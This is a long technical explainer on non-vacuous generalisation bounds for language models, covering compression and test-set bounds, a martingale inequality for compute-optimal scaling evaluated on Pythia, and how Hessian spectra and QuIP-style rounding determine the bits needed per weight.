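But if the weights don't depend on Amber, there is a much better bound available. The model then counts as fixed in advance, so the description length drops out. The remaining margin for 1.2 trillion tokens is about 0.00002 bits. Lotfi and colleagues estimated the loss from a random sample of 10,000 tokens, which adds

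18.1 × √( log(1/0.05) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.22 bits

Their compression bound already includes this term, and a sample of a million tokens would reduce the term to 0.02 bits. The plain test would therefore give a bound of about 3 bits for the 70-billion-parameter model, instead of 6.14 bits.

Held-out tests usually give tighter bounds than PAC-Bayes. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) lists 11 classification experiments in which researchers used part of the data to choose the prior for a PAC-Bayes bound. A plain test-set bound was tighter in ten of them. The standard objection to test sets, which *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) takes from earlier work by Langford, is that one cannot train on them. This matters when there are only a few hundred examples. With about 30 data points, Foong (2021) found in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small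 Data Regime?* that PAC-Bayes bounds came close to commonly used test-set bounds, although the sharpest test-set bounds were still better. For a language model, the loss of training data is negligible, since 10,000 held-out tokens are less than a hundred-millionth of Amber's training data.

The compression bound is more useful if LLaMA2 trained on some of Amber, which is likely because both probably contain a lot of the same public web text. Those pages would not be held-out data, so the bound without a complexity term would be invalid. The compression bound would still hold, even if someone had chosen the weights specifically to do well on Amber. Its extra 3.6 bits therefore protect against an unknown overlap between LLaMA2's training data and the evaluation data.

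Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal give the other reason to prefer a compression bound, which is that a plain test doesn't explain why the loss is low. In their 2022 paper on images, Lotfi and colleagues argued that a bound whose prior does not depend on the data accounts for all of learning, whereas a held-out test takes the trained model as given. But this argument applies only when the model's loss on its own training data is known. If LLaMA2 had not been trained on Amber, its loss there would be an ordinary test loss, and adding a complexity term to it would explain nothing about training. The ordinary GPT-2 models have a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI trained them on WebText, an unreleased corpus that OpenWebText imitates. The clearest evidence is therefore the 7.65-bit bound for the Monarch model, which Lotfi and colleagues trained on OpenWebText themselves.

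### How much language do the bounds capture?

Markov chains are simple tables of how often each token follows the previous k tokens. They also have non-vacuous bounds, so Lotfi and colleagues used them to judge how much GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits certifies. They computed the token-level bound for chains with several values of k, and for versions of GPT-2 small that could see only k tokens of context.

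| Tokens of context | Bound for Markov chain | Bound for GPT-2 small, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

The best Markov chain has a bound of 10.5 bits, so GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits certifies more than the statistics of adjacent tokens. The longer chains are weak baselines because Lotfi and colleagues trained them on only a million tokens, and most five-token sequences in new text would not appear in a sample of that size. They smoothed the chains with a uniform distribution, but falling back on shorter contexts when a longer one was missing from the sample would probably have worked better.

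The GPT-2 column is more informative. With four tokens of context, GPT-2's bound is 7.9 bits, and the remaining 1,020 tokens lower it by only 0.3 bits. What a language model learns about sentences, paragraphs and topics therefore has little effect on the bound, although it matters a great deal for text quality.

A second experiment tested which kinds of knowledge survive compression. Lotfi and colleagues generated 984 sequences of 30 integers each from short arithmetic programs, and made random sequences from the same integers. They trained one GPT-2 small model on the structured sequences and another on the random ones, each for 1,000 passes over the data. They then rounded the weights of both models to fewer and fewer allowed values.

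The model trained on random sequences lost its accuracy much sooner. One would expect this from description lengths, because a short program determines each structured sequence. A model that has found the pattern has little to store, but random sequences must be recorded item by item. Both models had to reproduce data they had already seen, so the experiment measured how well learned sequences survive rounding and did not test generalisation directly. It suggests that a language model loses arbitrary facts before regular patterns when rounding removes information. Rounding that preserves most of the patterns tightens the bound, because it shortens the description without raising the training loss much.

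## How does the bound for compute-optimal models work, and what value does it give?

The token-level bounds for LLaMA2 got worse with model size because the number of tokens stayed at 1.2 trillion while the number of parameters grew tenfold. Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi and colleagues calculated how the bound changes when parameters and tokens grow together, and they replaced Azuma's inequality with a sharper one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, rounded to 4 bits per weight, their inequality limits the generalisation gap to about 2.2 nats (3.1 bits) per token, plus whatever loss the rounding adds. Azuma's inequality would give about 3.4 nats.

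### Twenty tokens per parameter

The argument starts from a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after a single pass over D training tokens:

R(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model could avoid, A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the five constants to more than 400 language models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a 70-billion-parameter model from the same work.

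Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed computing budget fixes the product ND. A developer can still choose between a larger model with less text and a smaller model with more. Suppose we raise N by 1% and lower D by 1%, which leaves the cost unchanged. The second term of the formula then falls by about α% of its value, and the third rises by about β% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel, so

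αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which doesn't depend on the compute budget. A developer with a hundred times more computing power should therefore use ten times more of each. Models trained with the best split are called compute-optimal, and the usual estimate of the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter.

If the exponents differ, N/D changes with the computing budget, in proportion to (ND)^((β−α)/(α+β)). The original fit had α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which implies that the best number of tokens per parameter rises by about 22% with each tenfold increase in computing power. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the law to all the experiments, including five outliers, and got α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, which implies a fall of about 27%. Their best estimate was 25.6 tokens per parameter,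 and their range was consistent with 20.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found it unclear how the original work had counted parameters, with plausible readings differing by up to 15%. Under all three readings they tried, the ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter and fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computing power, though they say the uncertainty is too large for strong conclusions about the trend.

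Finzi and colleagues treat the exponents as equal and set N/D to 1/20. The complexity C is the description length in nats divided by the number of tokens, and a description with b bits per parameter takes bN·log 2 nats. So

C ≈ (N/D)·b·log 2

which is 0.139 for 4 bits per parameter, whatever the size of the model.

### Measuring how far losses stray

Azuma's inequality gives a margin of Δ·√(C/2), where Δ is the width of the interval that contains every loss. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and moderate smoothing, Δ is about 13 nats. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which each token's loss jumps between the two ends of that interval, though real losses rarely do this. Freedman's inequality, from 1975, also uses the variance of each loss given the preceding text. But that variance depends on the true probabilities of the next token, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

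Finzi and colleagues replaced the unknown variance with something they could compute. Let ℓ_k be the model's loss on the k-th token, and let Y_k be the average loss at that position under the model's own predicted probabilities. We can calculate Y_k before seeing the k-th token, so it is what probability theorists call predictable.

For example, suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30 nats, so Y_k is 0.33 nats. The actual loss will be 0.22 below this reference or 1.98 above it. If the model instead gives eight tokens equal probability, the context is harder to predict, but Y_k and the loss are both 2.08 nats whichever token comes next.

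The reference need not be accurate. A badly calibrated model will have losses far from Y_k, which loosens the bound without invalidating it.

### Proving the inequality

The proof uses the function

v(x) = x − log(1 + x)

which is close to x²/2 when x is small and grows without limit as x approaches −1. Its useful property is that exp(x − v(x)) is exactly 1 + x.

Let m_k be the true expected loss at position k given the preceding text. This is the quantity that we want to bound on average, but we can't compute it. Fix a number t > 0 and define

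M_k = exp( t(m_k − ℓ_k) − v(t(Y_k − ℓ_k)) )

The first part of the exponent measures how much lower the observed loss was than the expected one. The second part is a correction that contains only Y_k and ℓ_k, both of which we can observe.

To find the average of M_k, write μ = t(m_k − Y_k), which is already determined by the preceding text. Then t(m_k − ℓ_k) equals μ + t(Y_k − ℓ_k), and the property of v gives

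M_k = e^μ · (1 + t(Y_k − ℓ_k))

The average of t(Y_k − ℓ_k) over possible next tokens is −μ, so the average of M_k is e^μ(1 − μ). This is at most 1 for every μ, because 1 − μ ≤ e^(−μ).

Now multiply M₁, M₂ and so on together. The running product behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are fair or unfavourable. Such a process is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most ε of ever reaching 1/ε. For instance, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. Taking logarithms and dividing by tD, we find that with probability at least 1 − ε,

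average of (m_k − ℓ_k) ≤ log(1/ε)/(tD) + (1/t) · average of v(t(Y_k − ℓ_k))

The left-hand side is the token-wise generalisation gap, the same quantity that Lotfi and colleagues bounded with Azuma's inequality.

The logarithm in v requires t(Y_k − ℓ_k) > −1, so t must be below 1/Δ, where Δ is the most by which a loss can exceed its reference. We must also choose t before seeing the data, although the best value depends on the data. Finzi and colleagues therefore set t = s/Δ, prove the inequality for every s in a finite grid K of numbers between 0 and 1, and use the s that gives the lowest bound. The union bound adds log |K|. For their grid of 1,000 evenly spaced values, this is 6.9 nats in total, which is negligible when divided by billions of tokens.

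A second union bound, over all possible models, replaces log(1/ε) with the description length L(h) plus log(|K|/δ). Dividing this sum by D gives the complexity C, and the result is

token-wise gap ≤ ΔC + Σ√C

Here Σ is the loss variation. It absorbs everything that the first term leaves over:

Σ√C = minimum over s of [ ΔC(1 − s)/s + (Δ/s) · average of v(s(Y_k − ℓ_k)/Δ) ]

Finzi and colleagues also prove a simpler version, with a slightly larger C, in which Σ is twice the root-mean-square distance between the losses and their references. They find that the full minimisation gives a value about five times smaller.

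### Why the main term is proportional to C

Replacing v(x) with x²/2 makes the trade-off easier to see. If S is the root-mean-square distance between losses and references, the bound on the gap is roughly

C/t + tS²/2

A larger t reduces the first part and increases the second. If t were unrestricted, the best choice would be t = √(2C)/S. The bound would then be √2·S·√C, which still shrinks only with the square root of the complexity.

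But t has to stay below 1/Δ. Suppose that C is 0.139, Δ is 12.9 nats and S is 2 nats. Without the restriction, the best t would be 0.26, far above the limit of 0.078. The best permitted t is therefore close to the limit, which gives ΔC + S²/(2Δ), or about 1.79 + 0.16 nats. The term proportional to C is over 90% of the total. Azuma's inequality gives about 3.4 nats here, even with the best amount of smoothing.

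The new inequality's advantage over Azuma's grows as descriptions get shorter, because halving the description length halves ΔC but reduces Azuma's margin by only 29%. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight on 1.2 trillion tokens, Azuma's margin was about 3.6 bits. The new inequality gives about 1.8 bits, including smoothing but before accounting for loss variation.

The improvement from √C to C holds only down to a certain complexity. In the example, once C falls below about 0.012, t can take its unrestricted optimum and the bound again shrinks with √C. Σ then rises towards √2·S, which is 2.8 nats here. A value of Σ measured at a complexity of 0.139 will therefore be too low for a much more compressed model.

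### Was it the first inequality of its kind?

In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) proved a martingale concentration inequality whose variance term can be evaluated on the original data. They developed it for experiments that people monitor continuously, such as tests of two versions of a website. Finzi and colleagues later proved another such inequality and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first.

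The theorem covers any sequence of bounded quantities, which need not be independent or share a mean. For each quantity, the user picks a predictable reference. The theorem then bounds the difference between the sequence's average and the average of its conditional expectations, using the sum of the quantities' squared distances from their references. It holds at every sample size at once. The bound for compute-optimal models has the same kind of variance term, with the token-wise gap as the distance.

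The proofs are almost the same too. If the losses are rescaled so that Δ = 1, and ξ is the reference minus the loss, both proofs subtract a correction from sξ in an exponent so that the exponential is at most 1 + sξ. Finzi and colleagues subtract v(sξ), which makes the exponential equal to 1 + sξ. Howard and colleagues subtract (−log(1 − s) − s)·ξ², which is always at least as large. At s = 0.9 and small ξ, the first correction is about 0.4ξ² and the second is about 1.4ξ². The difference is substantial for language models at 4 bits per weight, because their best s is close to 1.

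Another precedent is Wintenberger's (2014) *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation*, which proves a martingale inequality that uses the squared differences instead of their conditional variances. The proof starts from log(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x > −1/2. The resulting bounds for online prediction contain only observable second-order terms. *Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Martingales* also refines Freedman's inequality for bounded martingale differences and applies the refined version to online learning.

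Finzi and colleagues contributed a tighter correction, a natural choice of reference for language models, and the application to pretraining. The error about priority doesn't affect the validity of their bound.

### The cost of smoothing

The inequality requires a finite Δ, so Finzi and colleagues use prediction smoothing. Their Lemma 3.3 mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gets weight α. Their main theorem instead states the mixture in terms of losses, as (1 − α) times the loss plus α/V. This appears to be a mistake, since the proof mixes probabilities.

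Smoothing raises the loss on good predictions and caps the loss on the worst ones at log(V/α). Together these cost at most

−log(1 − α + α/V) + C·log(V/α)

Earlier bounds required a search over α, but here calculus gives the best value, which is approximately C/(1 + C). For C = 0.139 it is 0.12. Substituting it gives a cost of at most

C log V + (1 + C)·log(1 + C) − C log C

and the last step of the proof replaces everything after C log V with the simpler but larger expression √(2C). At C = 0.139, this raises the smoothing cost from 0.42 to 0.53 nats.

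The simplification matters more for heavily compressed models. At C = 0.001, smoothing adds 0.008 nats before the last step of the proof and 0.045 after it. Finzi and colleagues say that √(2C) would eventually dominate their bound at very large scales, and suggest that a better treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. But the second-to-last line of their proof already avoids this term, since the expression there shrinks roughly in proportion to C·log(1/C). The remaining square root comes from the loss variation.

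The theorem also computes Σ from the rounded model's unsmoothed losses, whereas the inequality applies to the smoothed model. A strict calculation would use the smoothed losses, but the difference is probably small because smoothing mainly lowers the few largest losses.

### The assembled bound

The complete bound for a model rounded to b bits per weight and then smoothed is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

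The training loss is computed on the original full-precision model, so the first and last terms together are the training loss of the rounded model. The left-hand side is the token-wise risk, not the loss on new documents.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate the size of the terms with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter. They round C to 1/9 and log V to 11, and take both Σ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1. The penalty is then

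11/9 + 1/30 + 1.4/3 + 1/10 ≈ 1.8 nats

With unrounded values of C and log V, the penalty is about 1.7 nats. Assuming a training loss of around 2 nats for a typical model, the bound is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits, compared with 10.8 nats for random guessing. The bound is also well below the loss achievable from token frequencies alone, so it certifies that the model uses context. But the penalty is almost as large as the training loss, while the true generalisation gap after a single pass over the data is tiny.

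The value of 0.1 for Σ is optimistic. Finzi and colleagues measured Σ for a range of models and fitted the formula

Σ ≈ 0.27 + 8337·N^(−0.54)

which never falls below 0.27. For a model with 1 billion parameters it gives 0.39. At 4 bits per weight, with GPT-2's vocabulary, the terms are as follows:

- C log V = 0.139 × 10.8 ≈ 1.50 nats
- √(2C) ≈ 0.53 nats
- Σ√C = 0.39 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14 nats

The total is 2.17 nats, excluding the quantisation gap. A 10% error in estimating the loss variation would change the bound by only about 0.01 nats, though an error ten times larger would matter.

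### Results for Pythia

Computing the bound requires a model's training data, and saved checkpoints make it possible to choose the ratio of tokens to parameters. Finzi and colleagues used EleutherAI's Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because their checkpoints and training data are public. The data is the Pile, a large collection of English writing and code. For each model, they looked for the checkpoint at which it had seen about 20 tokens per parameter.

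The two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, lacked checkpoints at the right ratio. A 70-million-parameter model reaches 20 tokens per parameter after only 1.4 billion tokens, very early in the run, when there were few checkpoints. The available ones had too many tokens per parameter, which would have made the bounds look better than they should. Finzi and colleagues interpolated between checkpoints to get values at the right ratio, so these two points are estimates and not bounds on any actual model.

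They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the rest to compensate. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantise properly. They suggest that the drop in learning rate at the end of training may have been responsible, since this was the only checkpoint from that stage. This model would have been the most useful test of whether the trends continue.

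They estimated the training loss and Σ from 10,000 randomly chosen tokens, and used Hoeffding's inequality to account for the difference from the full training set. With a loss range of 12.9 nats and a 1% chance of failure, that step adds about 0.2 nats, more than the loss variation adds for a 1-billion-parameter model. A sample of a million tokens would reduce it to 0.02 nats.

All the bounds were non-vacuous, and both the bounds and the training loss improved with model size. C log V was the largest part of the penalty, and √(2C) was the second largest. The quantisation gap and the loss variation each added a fraction of a nat and decreased as the models grew. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the floor of 0.27 in Σ reflects the varentropy of text, which is the variance in loss that even a perfect model would have.

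### What shrinks as models grow

Under the fitted formula for Σ, the penalty changes little with model size when the number of bits per weight is fixed. The figures below assume 4 bits, 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-2's vocabulary, and leave out the quantisation gap. The last row extrapolates far beyond the models Finzi and colleagues measured.

| Parameters | C log V | √(2C) | Σ√C | Total (nats) |
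|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 2.31 |
| 1 billion | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 2.17 |
| 7 billion | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 2.14 |
| 1 trillion | 1.50 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.13 |

The two largest terms depend only on C, which is the same in every row, so together they add 2.03 nats at every model size. Loss variation falls by 0.16 nats between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, but by less than 0.02 nats as the parameter count then grows more than a hundredfold.

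The title *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* is true of the bound on the loss, which falls mainly because larger models fit their training text better. The bound on the generalisation gap also falls, but at 4 bits per weight it levels off above 2 nats, so it can't explain why the measured gap stays negligible as models grow.

Even the small improvement depends on a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power lowered the best ratio from 20 to 19, which is within the range of slopes that Schaeffer and colleagues found. C would rise by 5%, adding about 0.09 nats to the penalty. The same increase makes a compute-optimal model about three times larger, which for a model of 1 billion parameters reduces the loss variation by only about 0.02 nats.

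Developers can tighten the bound by training on more text than the compute-optimal ratio requires. They often do this anyway, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, C log V falls to 0.15 nats and √(2C) to 0.17. The bound is therefore much tighter for small models with long training runs, but not for compute-optimal models.

On that path, only a shorter description per parameter can keep reducing the gap:

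| Bits per parameter | C | C log V | √(2C) | Sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 1.13 | 0.46 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Rounding each weight separately uses at least 1 bit per weight, so the last row needs a different kind of description. Qiu and colleagues later used the same inequality with a code that doesn't store the weights.

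Between 4 bits and 1, removing a bit improves the bound as long as it raises the quantisation gap by less than the reduction in the other terms, which is a little under half a nat. Finzi and colleagues used 4 bits for every model, although their theorem allows a different number for each. If larger models can tolerate coarser rounding, the best number of bits falls as models grow, and so does C.

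## How does the Hessian spectrum decide how many bits a model needs?

The bound that Finzi and colleagues evaluated for Pythia uses the measured quantisation gap, not the Hessian. In a separate argument in their appendix, they use the Hessian to try to explain why rounding raises the loss so little and why larger models might need fewer bits, which would tighten the bounds for those models.

Suppose we are willing to let rounding raise the loss by Q nats. The appendix concludes that the number of bits needed per weight satisfies

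b ≤ log₂( Tr(H^(1/2)) / √(NQ) ) + ½·log₂ log(2N²/δ) − ½

Here N is the number of weights, δ is a small failure probability, and Tr(H^(1/2)) is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The inequality means this many bits are enough, though fewer might work.

### Expanding the loss around the trained weights

Let w be the list of trained weights, ŵ the rounded ones, and e = ŵ − w the rounding errors. Taylor's theorem gives

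loss(ŵ) = loss(w) + g·e + ½·eᵀHe

where g is the gradient of the loss at w, and H is the Hessian at some point on the straight line between w and ŵ. With H taken at that point, the formula is exact. The term eᵀHe adds up, over all the eigenvectors of H, the eigenvalue times the squared length of e in that direction.

The appendix leaves out the factor ½. This is harmless, because it only makes the final number of bits half a bit too high.

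At an exact minimum the gradient is zero, but training stops before it reaches one. Finzi and colleagues make the gradient term, g·e, zero on average by rounding at random. A weight that lies 30% of the way from one allowed value to the next goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, so its average error is zero, and so is the average of g·e, whatever the gradient is. They add that with so many weights g·e should stay close to its average. If the errors were independent, g·e would typically be as large as one weight's error times the length of the gradient. If the errors all lined up with the gradient, g·e could be up to √N times larger for N weights, or about 30,000 times for a billion weights.

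If random rounding raises the loss by Q on average, at least one possible outcome raises it by Q or less. The model's description contains only the chosen outcome, so one such outcome is enough, and the argument works even if the sum doesn't stay close to its average.

Methods used in practice mostly round each weight to the nearest allowed value, which is biased. *BARQ* points out that small rounding errors don't by themselves remove the gradient term. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) found that this term was not negligible in Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Rounding weights in sequence moves the model away from its minimum, so the remaining weights have a gradient even if they had none at the start.

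### Correcting each weight for earlier errors

The remaining term is ½·eᵀHe. The simplest approach is to round each weight separately. If σ² is the average squared error of one rounding, the average of eᵀHe is at most σ²·Tr(H), where Tr(H) is the sum of the eigenvalues of H.

Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, proved that a method they named LDLQ does better. It rounds the weights in order, first adjusting each one to make up for earlier rounding errors.

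Take a valley like the one in the earlier two-weight example, with curvature 100 across it and 0.04 along it, but turned by 45 degrees so that it runs diagonally. Raising both weights together is steep, and raising one while lowering the other is almost flat. The loss rises by

½·(50.02·e₁² + 99.96·e₁e₂ + 50.02·e₂²)

Completing the square gives

½·( 0.08·e₁² + 50.02·(e₂ + 0.9992·e₁)² )

The first error costs almost nothing by itself. What matters is that the second error nearly cancels it.

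Suppose the weights are 0.31 and 0.51 and the allowed values are multiples of 0.2. Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.4 and 0.6, with errors of 0.09 each, and the loss rises by 0.81 nats. LDLQ also rounds the first weight to 0.4. It then lowers the target for the second weight by 0.9992 × 0.09, to about 0.42, and rounds that to 0.4. The second error is now larger in size, at −0.11, but the loss rises by only 0.01 nats.

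Completing the square works for any number of weights, as long as H has no negative eigenvalues:

eᵀHe = d₁η₁² + d₂η₂² + … + d_Nη_N²

Each η_k is the error on weight k plus a fixed combination of the errors on earlier weights. LDLQ subtracts that combination from the target before rounding, so η_k is just the rounding error for the adjusted target. Since its average square is at most σ², the average of eᵀHe is at most σ² times the sum of the d's. With random rounding, the errors still average zero after these adjustments, so the gradient term drops out.

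In the example, the d's sum to 50.1, while Tr(H) is 100.04. Chee and colleagues found that the sum was at most 0.65 times the trace for the proxy Hessians of Meta's open OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. By the formula above, that saves at least 0.3 bits per weight.

### Why a random rotation helps

LDLQ doesn't help when the weights don't interact. In the original two-weight example, the loss was steep in w₁ and flat in w₂, so adjusting w₂ could not make up for an error in w₁. Assigning 7 bits to w₁ and 1 bit to w₂ would solve the problem, but with a billion weights the description would also have to record which weights got the extra bits.

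Chee and colleagues rotate the weights at random before rounding and reverse the rotation afterwards. The rotation leaves the Hessian's eigenvalues unchanged but spreads each eigenvector across all the weights. They call a Hessian μ-incoherent if no entry of any eigenvector exceeds μ/√N in size. An eigenvector has length 1, so if it is spread evenly over its N entries, each has size 1/√N and μ is 1. If it points along a single weight, μ is √N.

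After a random rotation, each entry behaves like a Gaussian variable with variance 1/N. The chance that one entry exceeds a is at most 2·exp(−a²N/2), and there are N² entries. Setting N² times this chance equal to δ gives

μ = √( 2·log(2N²/δ) )

For a billion weights and δ = 1%, μ is about 9.7, so the largest of 10¹⁸ entries is less than ten times the typical size.

Finzi and colleagues use a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, which is only approximately a rotation. In *QuIP#*, Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024) proved the same value of μ for an exact rotation that randomly flips the signs of the weights and then applies the Hadamard transform, a fixed matrix.

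None of this lengthens the model's description by much. A random seed reproduces the rotation, as it did for the random directions in SubLoRA. The Hessian doesn't need storing either, because it only influences which rounded weights are chosen, much as the training data do.

For a μ-incoherent Hessian, Chee and colleagues proved that

d₁ + … + d_N ≤ (μ²/N)·Tr(H^(1/2))²

LDLQ's adjustments are the best possible among those that depend linearly on earlier errors, so any other linear rule gives an upper limit on the sum. The proof uses a rule whose adjustments are the entries of H^(1/2) divided by a number α. Adding one weight at a time shows that the covariance matrix of the errors never exceeds σ²α·H^(−1/2), provided that α is at least as large as every diagonal entry of H^(1/2). The average of eᵀHe is then at most σ²α·Tr(H·H^(−1/2)) = σ²α·Tr(H^(1/2)).

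Incoherence gives a suitable α. Each diagonal entry of H^(1/2) is a sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues, each multiplied by a squared eigenvector entry, which is at most μ²/N. So α = (μ²/N)·Tr(H^(1/2)) is large enough, and the average of eᵀHe is at most

(μ²σ²/N)·Tr(H^(1/2))²

For the diagonal valley, N is 2, μ is 1, and the limit on the sum of the d's is ½·(10 + 0.2)² = 52.0. The actual sum is 50.1.

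This result requires the rotation. Chee and colleagues proved that, among all Hessians with the same eigenvalues, the worst case for LDLQ is as bad as rounding every weight separately. This happens when the Hessian's steep directions line up with individual weights.

### Solving for the number of bits

Suppose that the weights lie between 0 and 1 and that the 2^b allowed values are evenly spaced. The rounding error is at most about half of 2^(−b), so σ² = 2^(−2b−2). Putting this and μ² into the limit, and setting the result equal to Q, gives

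Q = 2·log(2N²/δ) · 2^(−2b−2) · Tr(H^(1/2))² / N

4^b = log(2N²/δ) · Tr(H^(1/2))² / (2NQ)

Taking base-2 logarithms and halving gives the formula in the appendix, so the algebra there is right. But the derivation omits the factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion, and restoring it changes the last term from −½ to −1.

Each extra bit cuts the loss rise to a quarter but adds a little under half a nat to the bound, so the best compromise is to stop adding bits when the loss rise is about a third of a nat. The curvature affects only how many bits it takes to reach that figure, not the figure itself. It therefore makes sense to hold the loss rise, Q, fixed when comparing models of different sizes.

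The double logarithm grows very slowly, but it still contributes 2.8 bits for a billion weights. Most of this is probably slack, because the proof bounds every eigenvector entry by the largest one. A bound on the diagonal entries of H^(1/2), which are weighted averages over all the eigenvectors, would be enough. If many eigenvalues contribute to Tr(H^(1/2)), a random rotation brings these averages very close to Tr(H^(1/2))/N. The factor μ² is then effectively about 1 instead of 93, and the number of bits falls by about 3.3.

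### When do larger models need fewer bits?

Apart from the double logarithm, N enters the formula only through Tr(H^(1/2))/√N. The number of bits therefore falls as models grow if Tr(H^(1/2)) grows more slowly than √N.

Larger models are not necessarily easier to round just because Tr(H^(1/2)) grows more slowly than N. If it grew like N^0.7, a tenfold larger model would need 0.66 more bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues conclude from a measured spectrum that Tr(H^(1/2)) grows sublinearly, but this doesn't justify their further claim that larger models should be easier to round.

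The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler condition under which the number of bits at least doesn't grow:

Tr(H^(1/2))² ≤ N·Tr(H)

Dividing by N and substituting into the formula gives

b ≤ ½·log₂( Tr(H)/Q ) + ½·log₂ log(2N²/δ) − ½

If the sum of the eigenvalues stays bounded as models grow, the first term does too, but it need not fall. For example, if the same total curvature were spread equally over all N directions, Tr(H^(1/2)) would grow in proportion to √N.

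To see how fast the spectrum must decay, suppose the k-th largest eigenvalue is λ₁·k^(−s), with λ₁ the same for every model size. For s below 2, Tr(H^(1/2)) is roughly proportional to N^(1 − s/2), and dividing by √N leaves N^((1−s)/2). The number of bits therefore falls as N grows if s is greater than 1. The figures below are calculated by putting this assumed spectrum into the formula, not measured on any model.

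| Decay exponent s | Change in bits per weight from 1 to 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.33 |
| 2.0 | −1.51 |

The double logarithm adds 0.07 bits to every row, so s has to be slightly above 1 for the total to fall at these sizes.

A fall of 0.33 bits would lower the bound by about 0.15 nats, which is small compared with a penalty of about 2 nats. The fall would disappear if the largest eigenvalue grew by 58% with each tenfold increase in size. The argument therefore depends on the scale of the spectrum as well as its shape, and on how both change with N.

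### Which steps are assumed

LDLQ needs H before it rounds the weights, but the H in the exact expansion depends on the rounded weights. We can avoid this circularity by using the Hessian at the trained weights, which introduces an error term. *BARQ* (2026) bounds this term by (L₃/6)·‖e‖³, where L₃ is a bound on the third derivative of the loss and ‖e‖ is the length of the rounding error vector. With N weights and a typical error of σ per weight, ‖e‖ is about σ√N, so it can be large for a model with a billion weights even if each weight's error is tiny.

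*Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) tested how well the expansion predicts the rise in loss when a language model's weights are rounded. The gradient and Hessian terms together underestimated the rise by more than a factor of ten. The prediction became more accurate as the weights were moved a smaller fraction of the way from their trained values to their rounded ones, and at 1% of the distance or less the gradient term alone was quite accurate.

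This is consistent with the formula, whose H can be much steeper than the Hessian at the trained weights. But a spectrum measured at the trained weights may underestimate how many bits the model needs. If the relevant curvature is ten times greater than measured, each weight needs another 1.7 bits.

The formula takes the square root of every eigenvalue, so it only works if none are negative. Trained networks usually have some negative eigenvalues. In the rounding experiment just described, the second-order terms were negative, which can only happen if the Hessian has negative eigenvalues.

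Finzi and colleagues handle negative eigenvalues by adding a constant c to every eigenvalue, where −c is the most negative one. This still gives a valid upper limit, but it can undermine the conclusion. Nearly all the eigenvalues of a large network are close to zero, so after the shift they are close to c, and Tr(H^(1/2)) is about N√c. If c stayed fixed, the number of bits would rise by 1.7 with each tenfold increase in model size. To prevent any rise, c would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/N.

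It is better to replace the negative eigenvalues with zero and leave the rest unchanged. This also cannot decrease eᵀHe, so the limit stays valid, and Tr(H^(1/2)) then includes only the positive eigenvalues.

Finzi and colleagues say they assume, only for illustration, that weights lie between 0 and 1. After a random rotation, the weights look roughly Gaussian, and the largest of a billion is about seven times the root-mean-square weight. If the root mean square were 0.02, the weights would span a range of about 0.29, and each would need 1.8 fewer bits than the formula gives. If typical weights get smaller as models grow, the number of bits would fall further.

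A finite range causes another problem, because LDLQ's adjustments can push a target outside it. Chee and colleagues constructed an example in which cutting off such targets makes LDLQ worse than plain rounding, though they didn't see this happen in practice. They also proved a guarantee for a modified algorithm that keeps every target in range with high probability. This guarantee replaces the assumption about the range with the size of the weights and depends on Tr(H^(1/2)) in the same way.

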